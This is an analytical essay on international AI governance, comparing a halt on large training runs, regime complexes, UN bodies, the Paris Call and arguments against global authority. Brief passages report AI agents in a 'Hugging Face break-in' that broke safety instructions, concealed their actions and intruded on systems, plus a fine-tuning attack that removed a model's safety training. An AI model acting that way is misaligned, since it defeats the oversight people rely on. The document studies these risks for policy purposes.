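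Through Intelsat, the United States shared satellite technology in which it was well ahead, and it accepted a declining share of control in return for its partners' money and markets. Governments that want a joint AI project could offer Washington a similar deal. But the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a competing network in 1971. This did little harm, because a second satellite network mostly adds telephone lines. A second AI project outside the joint one would keep the race going, and the race might be more intense with only two competitors left.

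A joint project also depends on somebody knowing how to build very advanced AI safely. Scher and colleagues think that nobody at a company, regulator or international body knows how, and that changing who builds it would not help.

### Stopping short of superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. They want the US and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence until researchers can make it safe, which might take decades. People could keep using existing AI.

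The agreement's central rule would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The limit is strict enough to prevent anyone from training another model on the scale of China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

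To enforce the limits, the coalition would track AI chips and inspect the places that hold them. Outside monitored sites, nobody would be allowed to gather more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed for the low-precision arithmetic that developers often use in training, sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the upper limit, but only about a week to reach the lower one. A small hidden cluster would therefore have trouble breaking the main ban, but it could easily do work that needs approval.

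The limits would also weaken over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of the computation needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, someone could match today's result in four years for a hundredth of the money. Cheaper hardware accounts for some of this, and a ceiling on operations applies however cheap the hardware is. But better algorithms account for much of the rest, and they let developers get more out of each operation. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to enforce, which is much more intrusive than anything Ho and colleagues propose.

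The proposal moves away from a highly centralised authority. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the US and China as its first members, and others with significant power could join later. This is partly because the two countries distrust each other. Each will want to check for itself that the other isn't cheating, so the agreement supports their own intelligence gathering instead of asking them to rely on one neutral inspectorate. The design is also meant to minimise the number of parties that must agree to rule changes, since the right limits are uncertain and may need adjusting. The drawback is that most countries would live under rules they had little part in writing, and the coalition might impose economic sanctions on those that refused.

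Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would give up useful technology and end the American lead, that inspections might expose secrets, and that the political will for a halt does not exist. They still think a halt is worthwhile because many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome once AI outperforms humans at everything. Someone who thinks the real figure is far lower, or that companies can learn to control these systems as they build them, will think the proposal gives up far too much.

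It may also already be out of date. In November 2025 the authors believed their limits would be enough if governments adopted them immediately, but warned that progress could make them inadequate. Less than a year later, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about summer 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

### Who backs what in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI proposed a US-led international AI body that would include China. Three of the company's leaders had already written a 2023 article that Ho and colleagues list among the calls for a governance organisation. It isn't obvious why China would join a US-led body, and in July states signed a treaty in Shanghai founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

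That month, employees of the leading AI companies asked for something more limited in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement with 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" to deliberately control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories want the option of slowing down, but they don't call for an agency or an immediate halt. Experts told Fortune that a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less careful rivals, so companies need governments to act as a neutral party and confirm that all of them are slowing down at the same time.

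The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, says the number of signatories later rose to over 1,300. It has suggested two ways the US government could respond without a new organisation. The government could use its existing AI talks with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to check that they are followed, and it could have national AI institutes work together on the same problems.

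Most of Amodei's plan concerns American law, which Congress could change without other countries' agreement, although people sometimes describe the plan as a call for international control. His November essay outlines legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and give independent evaluators inside the company access similar to an employee's. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also wants US states to remain free to pass tougher rules.

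In his September essay, Amodei proposes three steps, the last of which is international. First, companies let in evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common limits. Third, the US and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". He says the steps need not come strictly in that order. In his November essay, he repeats the third step, specifically for China, and adds that the US should keep its export controls. He does not propose an agency, and he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

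It is hard to coordinate with China while denying it chips. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that Amodei's September essay also asked Washington to crack down on chip smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, and that China's commerce ministry attacked the essay. The law professor Peter Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the US should use the threat of throttling to get a deal that binds both sides. On that view, export controls are useful mainly as something to trade away, whereas Amodei wants to keep them.

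Amodei and Scher's group also differ on how much time the world needs. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time well. Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by the US and China alone would give the world about that long before somebody else caught up. So if Amodei is right, an agreement between those two governments might be enough. If making AI safe takes decades, as Scher and colleagues think it may, a worldwide agency becomes much more important.

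UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for the broadest arrangement. In Barbados on 23 November, he called on governments to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing the risks of AI, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Governments could meet that request either by creating a new agency or by giving more work to existing bodies.

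## The case for many linked bodies instead of one new agency

Governments could answer Guterres's call without founding an agency, by dividing the work among existing bodies and adding small ones to fill gaps. The result would be a regime complex. The best-known account of one is Keohane and Victor's *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), which explains why two decades of climate talks had failed to produce a comprehensive set of rules. It argues that a patchwork can be better than any single system that governments would actually accept.

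### Why states build several partial institutions

Climate policy is spread across many bodies partly because it involves very different jobs. Measuring emissions, paying to protect forests and regulating power stations call for different experts and often different members. Governments also disagree about how much they stand to gain, so a comprehensive treaty may not seem worth the concessions it would require. But the states that invest most in new institutions want to link issues together, so they don't want complete fragmentation either. Governments also took up the problem at different times, and they resist changes to arrangements they have already invested in.

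Governments are more likely to agree on something if they negotiate each issue separately. Suppose they need to agree on shared research, testing standards, incident reports and limits on the most dangerous work, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of success. Separate talks would have a 94 percent chance of producing at least one agreement and a 6 percent chance of producing all four. A single treaty that fails if any part fails would also have a 6 percent chance of success, but would otherwise produce nothing. However, a single treaty lets governments trade across issues, so a state that dislikes the limits might accept them in return for technology. Separate talks make such bargains harder, and the limits are probably the part most likely to fail.

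Keohane and Victor value flexibility because governments vary so much in what they are willing and able to do. In a later essay, *The Transnational Politics of Energy* (2013), they recommend working in small groups of relevant countries, on commitments that fit each country's interests as far as possible.

They don't think a patchwork works well automatically. Scattered institutions can produce chaos and multiply the points at which someone can block a decision. A summary from January 2010, the Harvard Project on Climate Agreements' *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, lists six tests:

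- whether the parts reinforce each other
- whether anyone can hold members to a standard and penalise them
- whether the rules are appropriate and reasonably well obeyed
- whether they are clear enough to support long-term investment
- whether the arrangement could survive a shock
- whether the rules match the science and can change with it

The climate complex of 2010 ranked low on all six criteria. A year later, Keohane and Victor saw little reason to expect it to cut emissions fast enough to stop warming at two degrees. They defend the regime complex as better than the realistic alternatives, but it could still be too weak for the problem.

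### The same argument for AI

Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick apply the theory to AI in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They think a regime complex for AI has at least four jobs: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing benefits and protecting collective security. Dividing these among institutions would let work proceed on all of them at once. It would also let membership vary, so that every state could discuss access to AI while a smaller group with the relevant expertise worked on testing. The regime complex could begin with non-binding declarations, without years of waiting for a treaty.

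Klein and Patrick also expect gaps, duplication and confusion about who is responsible. Governments may go "forum shopping", taking an issue to whichever body is most likely to give the answer they want, or set up rival bodies to undermine the existing ones. Klein and Patrick see cyberspace governance as a warning of how far discord among major powers can fragment a field. They recommend agreeing on shared principles early and seeking wide participation on some issues, and they approve of Britain's decision to invite China to its AI Safety Summit in 2023.

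Huw Roberts and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Global AI Governance: Barriers and Pathways Forward* (2024). They argue that competition over AI makes states reluctant to cooperate, and that the international institutions through which states would cooperate already work badly. A new agency would face both problems, so Roberts and colleagues want to give existing bodies more capacity and coordinate them better. They hope that progress in one area will encourage progress in others.

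Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp are less committed to either side. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), they compare the two designs using the history of other international regimes. A central body can carry more political weight and save governments from paying for, and sending delegates to, many separate forums. But it may be slow, and hard to fix if it is badly designed. It also has to choose between strict rules that few states accept and loose rules that many accept, whereas a network can have a strict club inside a larger, looser group. Even forum shopping can be useful, since it lets states get around a deadlocked body.

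They concluded that a well-designed central institution could help, but that locking in a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to continue for the time being, so they proposed watching whether the separate bodies organised themselves or proved inadequate.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a G7 summit that included AI executives, a UN dialogue, a telecommunications union summit and a Chinese conference, all within about six weeks. Some of this work builds on what other bodies have done. For example, the G7's reporting framework for AI companies is meant to encourage the use of an existing classification of AI incidents from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. But a Chinese government research academy launched its own initiative to pool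 the evaluation of AI models, although several governments already had a network for that. Participants at a meeting Tanner and colleagues organised worried that WAICO and Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with supply chains, would together encourage countries to see AI governance as a contest between two camps.

An organisation could try to coordinate these bodies without having authority over them. For climate policy, *Strengthening the Transnational Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Abbott, 2013) suggests that leading organisations forge links between institutions, support the weaker ones and encourage new ones where there are gaps. One participant at the 2026 meeting saw the UN's most plausible role in AI as similar to that of an orchestra conductor. That may work for bodies that want to cooperate, but the UN couldn't do much about one that had set up a rival group.

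### Why the UN's advisers did not propose an agency

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, about forty experts appointed by Guterres, considered an agency in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), but did not recommend one at that stage. It instead proposed a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network for training people, a global fund, a framework for data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

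The advisers were responding more to gaps in representation, coordination and implementation than to the lack of an enforcer. They examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 belonged to none. A dialogue open to everyone addresses that problem more directly than an inspectorate would.

They did allow that states might need a stronger institution that could monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. This condition is sensible but vague, since it leaves open how serious the risks must be and who decides.

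The world may be closer to meeting it now. The UN's scientific panel has since suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. It also reported that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. These figures indicate who could build dangerous systems but don't measure how dangerous the systems are. With computing power this concentrated, an agreement among a few governments looks more useful than it would if the power were spread evenly.

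### The panel and the Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations (2026). They serve as individuals, and the UN does not review or approve their findings, which gives them more freedom than the IPCC's authors have.

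The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. Policymakers need evidence, but by the time it is clear, it may be too late to act. The co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence.

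A more specific brief about the Hugging Face break-in followed on 21 September. In a statement announcing it, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present together in a real system. The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel's more serious concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not consider the uncertainty reassuring.

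This is quick work for a UN body, and it suggests that a small panel can keep up with a fast-moving subject. But the panel covers only non-military AI, and its mandate runs for three years. It can warn governments that a kind of training is dangerous, but it can't require them to act.

The Dialogue is a meeting where governments are meant to listen. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, delegations from 163 countries came to the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, along with more than 1,000 organisations. The co-chairs then published a summary of where views were converging. The first two points seem unlikely to have drawn objections from any delegation. According to the UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they are that AI has both promise and wide-ranging implications, and that countries are unequally equipped to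 develop and govern it.

Participants disagreed more about priorities. In written submissions beforehand, governments ranked building countries' own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The US sent a White House adviser who stressed adoption and economic growth. The Dialogue will hold its second session in New York in May 2027 and has no mandate to meet after that.

### National institutes and a human rights treaty

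Several governments have institutes that test advanced AI models. In 2024, ten founding members, including the US, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, linked these institutes in a network. China was not among them. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare methods and run joint tests because two laboratories can get different results from the same model just by wording the questions differently.

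This network has the technical skill that the UN bodies lack, but an institute generally sees only what a developer or its own government lets it see. The American institute has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models. But in June 2026 a presidential order set up a separate, voluntary system for access to models before release and put the Treasury and the security agencies in charge. Tanner and colleagues say it is unclear whether that system will connect to the institute's work. If it doesn't, the part of the US government that talks to foreign testers may know less about the newest models than other agencies do.

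The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has taken a more legal approach with its Framework Convention on AI, a binding treaty that states outside Europe can join. The convention opened for signature in September 2024 and required five ratifications, including at least three from Council members, to enter into force. The number of signatures is therefore a poor guide to its legal effect.

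The convention requires its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI. For private companies, each state may either apply the convention's own obligations or take other measures to the same end. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it doesn't cover national defence. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention could help someone wrongly denied a benefit by a government algorithm, but it would do very little about a secret or military project to build a much more powerful model.

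### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI.

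The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public collection of test methods and results, and faster warnings about serious incidents. Developers also commit to having a way to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. This commitment would cover tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in, but the company would still decide when to shut a model down.

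Elsewhere the text is more tentative. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help with serious incidents. The Canadian version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification to that list, but the declaration creates no international body to carry it out.

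The Paris Call contains no shared risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions.

Britain wants to try the G20 group of large economies, which includes both the United States and China. It will chair the group in 2027 and hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI there. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the aims. It says AI should do what people want, and people should be able to step in when it goes wrong. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should also be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

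The British institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The Compact is still a proposal, and the G20 normally works through political commitments that no court can enforce. The Compact's main advantage over the Paris Call would be its membership, if the US and China agree to something more specific than the four aims.

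### Could the network stop a dangerous project?

Suppose a company is training a model that its safety staff believe could escape human control. The host government knows this but wants the model anyway because a rival country is close behind.

An employee could complain through one of the confidential channels that governments promised in the Paris Call, but the complaint would go to a government that already knows. The UN panel could publish a brief if it learned enough to write one. Delegates could raise the matter at the Dialogue in May. Foreign institutes could offer to test the model, but the company could decline. If the company had signed the Paris Call, it would have a way to shut the model down, but no outside authority could make it do so. Other governments could ban the finished product or threaten sanctions, but they could do that without the network.

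So the network cannot stop the project itself. It could still make a halt more likely by giving the company's government better evidence, or by warning other governments in time for them to put pressure on that government. This could be quite valuable if the company's government is uninformed or undecided, but much less so if it has made up its mind.

Defenders of the network don't all regard this as a defect that needs fixing now. The UN's advisers thought enforcement might become necessary later. Roberts and colleagues consider strengthening existing institutions more desirable and more realistic than creating an ambitious new one. Klein and Patrick come closest to asking for more. They want backstops for cases where governments cannot or will not regulate, and preparation for existential risks from more general AI, and they accept that some of this may require entirely new institutions.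 A regime complex can include a strong agency for one narrow task, so its defenders and the supporters of an AI agency disagree partly about timing and scope.

The comparison with climate change is also weakest here. A partial agreement to cut emissions still slows warming somewhat, but if only half the world's AI developers accept limits, one of the others might still cause the disaster that the limits were supposed to prevent.

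### Whether loose arrangements become stricter

The usual reply is that weak arrangements can grow stronger as governments first agree on principles, then get used to reporting and testing, and eventually accept binding rules they would have refused at the start. The Pew Center on Global Climate Change's *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes* (2010) argues that international regimes rarely emerge fully formed, and that gradual growth seemed the most politically promising way forward on climate. But it also concedes that there is no guarantee the process will be fast enough, and that a quicker one would be worth pursuing if it were possible.

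World trade is good evidence that hardening happens. Under the 1947 trade agreement known as GATT, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. The World Trade Organization, which replaced GATT in 1995, removed that power and added a court of appeal. This hardening took almost half a century, and one powerful member was able to undo an important part of it. The United States blocked the appointment of new judges, and the appeal court stopped hearing cases in December 2019.

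Climate policy has moved both toward and away from binding common rules. States agreed on a general framework in 1992 and on binding emission targets for richer countries in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. At Copenhagen in 2009, they failed to extend that approach and produced a non-binding accord instead. The 2015 Paris Agreement brought in nearly every country, partly because it softened the obligations by letting each country choose its own contribution. Keohane and Michael Oppenheimer, in *Paris*, regarded this as a decisive break from the unsuccessful Kyoto system, but one that meant accepting vague obligations and a great deal of discretion for governments.

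For AI there has been little time to find out. The European Union has turned some principles into law, and its transparency rules for AI took effect in August 2026. That same summer, it postponed its obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. The UN panel and Dialogue show that advice can become an institution fairly quickly, since the first Dialogue met in Geneva only about twenty-two months after the advisory body's report. But the panel estimates that the software tasks AI agents can handle double roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, their capacity would have grown between nine and forty-five times over those twenty-two months.

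## The case against new global authority

Supporters of an AI agency and supporters of a network disagree about design, but most want international bodies to have more say over dangerous technology. Others think this would be a mistake even if every government agreed to it. They worry about who would control such a body, what it would cost, whether it would work and what it might become, and a good answer to one of these worries doesn't settle the others.

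### Rules made by people whom voters can remove

The US government is the most powerful opponent of global authority over AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a UN meeting that the US rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Kratsios (2026) argued in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that AI governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people. He told other governments not to join international efforts that were purely symbolic or that sacrificed national self-determination.

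A serious democratic argument, which Kratsios doesn't spell out, is that an international agency's mistakes would be harder for voters to correct. Suppose an agency bans a model that diagnoses cancer better than doctors do, because the same model could help someone design a toxin. If Congress had passed the ban, American patients could campaign against the legislators responsible and perhaps vote them out. Under the agency, patients in Canada, say, might convince their own health minister and still fail to lift the ban, because Canada would have one vote among many, and some of the others would belong to governments that nobody elected.

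One reply is that voters' representatives would have agreed to the agency. Parliaments ratify treaties, and they also delegate decisions to central banks and courts that voters can't remove directly. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, gave Kratsios a different answer, saying that regulation stays in "sovereign jurisdictions" (NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*). This is true of the UN's scientific panel and its Dialogue, which cannot issue orders, but it wouldn't be true of an agency that could close a data centre.

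A better reply is that national elections leave out most of the people affected. Kratsios himself said that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms, more than three-quarters of them outside the United States. None of those foreign users can vote out a member of Congress who neglects AI safety. At the Security Council's debate in September 2025, Sierra Leone's foreign minister called for a global framework because a few countries and companies hold "such immense power over the rest of the world", according to a United Nations transcript.

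Kratsios's alternative is for countries to buy American chips and models and run them within their own borders. That would give a government more control over how its hospitals and schools use AI, but no say in how an American company tests its next model. The government would also still depend on Washington for supplies. According to Lawfare, the US used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and didn't let them return until July. Staying out of global agreements has a drawback for Americans too. Axios (2025) noted that the US may not be part of any global agreement on dealing with an AI disaster if one comes.

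### Trump's condition about China

President Donald Trump spoke against AI regulation at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but news reports differ on his wording. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that he opposed "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) has "globalist" in place of "robust". Someone who opposes globalist regulation could still support strict American laws, but an objection to robust regulation applies to strict rules whoever makes them, so it isn't really about accountability to voters. "Robust" is probably right, since Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) also uses it and relies on reports from the White House press pool.

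Earlier that month Trump had sounded more flexible. Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) quotes him: "I don't mind guardrails", as long as regulations don't put the US in "a deep second position" behind China. He said China had no such restrictions. But China has required security assessments for many public AI services since 2023, although its rules are largely about what the models may generate.

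This concession is important because, if the trouble with guardrails is that China would get ahead, then guardrails that also bind China should be acceptable. An agreement between the two governments is the obvious way to get them, and Trump has taken some small steps toward one. In September, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

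The US also persuaded 34 other countries to sign a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI, as Tanner and colleagues describe. So although it has withdrawn from several international bodies, it still makes international commitments. It seems to object mainly to institutions that could tell it what to do. That position is coherent, but it is about national power more than democracy.

### Cost and capture

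Regulators have an incentive to be too cautious. Suppose a new medical AI would save 100,000 lives a year. If a regulator takes six months to review it, 50,000 people die whom it would have saved, but nobody can identify them. If the regulator approves it quickly and it kills a hundred people, their families will know whom to blame. National regulators have the same incentive, but their mistakes are easier to see because patients do better in countries that approve the system sooner. If a global regulator delayed approval everywhere, there would be no such country for comparison.

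Kratsios warns that fear could hold back AI, as he thinks it held back nuclear power for decades. The comparison is weak evidence about global bodies, because national regulators, construction costs and public opposition were the main obstacles to nuclear power. The IAEA doesn't license reactors, and part of its job is to promote them.

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, made a broader case against global control in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues around AI and Robotics* (2023). He thinks that worldwide bans or a powerful AI regulator would hold back valuable uses, that some governments would cheat, and that serious enforcement would create its own dangers. He prefers flexible arrangements such as voluntary standards and continuing talks between governments, companies and professional bodies.

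Large companies might also welcome a global regulator. An industry "captures" its regulator when it gains so much influence that the rules come to serve the industry. Compliance costs can serve large companies because they weigh more heavily on small ones. Kratsios said in February that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure this year, or about $175 billion each. Safety tests and audits costing $50 million would equal 0.03 percent of such a company's infrastructure spending, but a quarter of the budget of a start-up that has raised $200 million. Large companies would also gain more from capturing a global regulator than a national one, because the start-up couldn't move to a country with lighter rules.

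Companies already take part in AI diplomacy. Tanner and colleagues describe a commission of about 44 members, launched in July 2026 with the head of the International Telecommunication Union, that includes heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. The commission has no regulatory power, but governments might well staff an AI agency similarly, because the companies employ so many of the people who understand the technology.

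David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan that Amodei published in November "regulatory capture". Some of the plan fits the charge, since a company as rich as Anthropic can more easily afford audits and outside testing. But the plan's waiting period for much stronger models would hurt the leading companies most and give the others time to catch up, which would be an odd request if Anthropic only wanted to protect its position. A company's motives also don't determine whether a rule is good, since a rule that makes Anthropic richer can still prevent an accident.

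The usual remedy for capture is to exempt smaller developers. This would work at first, but the exemption would be hard to maintain. If costs keep falling at the rate Ho and colleagues cite, a model that costs $1 billion to train today will cost $10 million in four years. A rule tied to what a model can do would then apply to start-ups, and raising the threshold would exempt dangerous models. On the other hand, leaving AI unregulated hasn't produced an industry of small firms either. Competing with $700 billion of infrastructure is a bigger obstacle for a newcomer than a $50 million audit.

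### Whether defences work better than limits

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through society over decades, much as electricity did, and that governments should concentrate on resilience. They think limiting who can have powerful models is a fragile strategy because it requires ever tighter control as models get cheaper to build, concentrates power in a few companies, and may leave everyone unprepared if one model leaks. Better defences protect people regardless of who the attacker is. An email filter, for example, stops a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it.

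The Hugging Face break-in gives this argument some support, because the company stopped the intruding agents without outside help. The US government is also investing in this kind of defence. According to Tanner and colleagues, its executive order of June 2026 told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies can voluntarily coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) applies a similar argument to open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run. Only 30 countries have public cloud centres with the specialised chips that AI needs, so downloading a model is one of the few ways much of the world can build its own AI. If governments restrict these models without offering an alternative, Gomes expects users to turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unapproved tools that nobody monitors. The restriction would then make the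 risk harder to see without necessarily reducing it.

Some of the evidence for this is good. In January 2025, DeepSeek produced a model that rivalled the leading systems, despite American export controls. US prosecutors later broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips in about eight months. At roughly $31,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. Together, they would need two or three days to reach the training limit that Scher and colleagues propose. So one smuggling ring could have ruined a worldwide halt, unless inspectors found the chips first.

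Gomes also cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. This worked on an open model and, through the company's own paid service, on a closed one, so keeping the weights secret isn't enough to prevent it. Secrecy still helps, because a company that notices abuse of its service can close the account, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

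Whether resilience is enough also depends on the kind of attack. Suppose a hundred people a year would use an AI model to attempt a serious attack. If limits on access keep the model from 90 of them and defences stop nine-tenths of the remaining attempts, one attack a year succeeds. Without the limits, ten succeed. Society could bear the expense of ten successful attacks on company networks but not ten engineered pandemics, and even one pandemic might be too many. Software companies can sometimes repair a flaw within days, but nobody can immunise eight billion people that quickly. Limits on access may therefore be useful even if they eventually fail, provided they give people a few years to prepare. Countries also can't build every defence alone. For early warning of a new pathogen, for example, a country needs other countries to report it.

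Narayanan and Kapoor have also accepted a limit to their view, in a joint paper with several people who wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid AI progress. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) says that AI with fully general human-level abilities would not be a normal technology if it were built and deployed in the near future, and that governments should watch for a secret, sudden acceleration in AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience therefore rests partly on a forecast of how fast AI will improve, and the faster it improves, the weaker their case gets.

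Gomes argues against restricting access, but he doesn't oppose international institutions. He wants safeguards built into chips so that an outsider could verify what kind of work a chip had been doing. Older chips lack this feature, and people would have good reason to worry about their privacy. He thinks the arrangement would probably require an international body with a role similar to the IAEA's.

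### The danger of the power itself

An authority that can stop any dangerous project anywhere might use the same power against its critics. Kratsios said in New Delhi that centralisation in the name of safety makes "tyrannical control" more likely. The economist Bryan Caplan had analysed the long-term danger much earlier, in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008).

Caplan asks why the worst dictatorships of the twentieth century didn't last. The Soviet Union became less brutal after Stalin died, and China after Mao died, because the next leaders didn't want to continue in the same way. Both countries also had richer and freer rivals, so their leaders and some of their people could see that their system was failing. A totalitarian world government would have no such rivals, and nobody could flee it. Better surveillance would help it find dissidents, and medicine that greatly extended life could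 keep its first ruler in power for centuries.

Caplan guesses that there is a 5 percent chance that such a government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He lowers that to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raises it to 25 percent if it falls to one. These are only one economist's guesses, but they show that he thinks the danger comes almost entirely from countries merging into larger states. An AI agency would leave the countries in place, so Caplan's figures are an argument against it only if it is likely to grow into something like a world government.

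Supporters of an agency say its founders could prevent abuse by giving it a narrow mandate, dividing control among several governments, or setting a date on which its powers expire. These safeguards would make abuse less likely, but each gets harder to keep as the agency becomes strong enough to do its job.

Scher and colleagues begin with a narrow mandate covering only large data centres, but end up wanting to prohibit some research as well. If the danger were something a student could make at home, the agency would have to watch homes. Bostrom has sketched an extreme version in which everyone wears a device that records them continuously. A mandate that names only one danger could be narrow on paper and still require the agency to know almost everything.

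Dividing control among governments makes abuse less likely, but it also blocks some justified shutdowns. Suppose five governments must all approve before the agency shuts a project down, and each has a 90 percent chance of approving a justified shutdown and a 30 percent chance of approving an abusive one. The agency would then carry out only 59 percent of the justified shutdowns, but just 0.2 percent of the abusive ones. If any three of the five were enough, it would carry out 99 percent of the justified ones and 16 percent of the abusive ones. The real figures would probably be worse, because this calculation treats the governments' decisions as independent. A government hosting a project will usually refuse to stop it, and under the unanimous rule it could block the shutdown alone.

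Expiry dates are useful only if governments are prepared to let the powers lapse. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Most of them welcomed the extension, and it didn't lead to tyranny, but the original date limited nothing. A firm date would cause a different problem for a halt on advanced AI, which might have to last for decades, because companies and armies would prepare for the day it ended and then resume the race.

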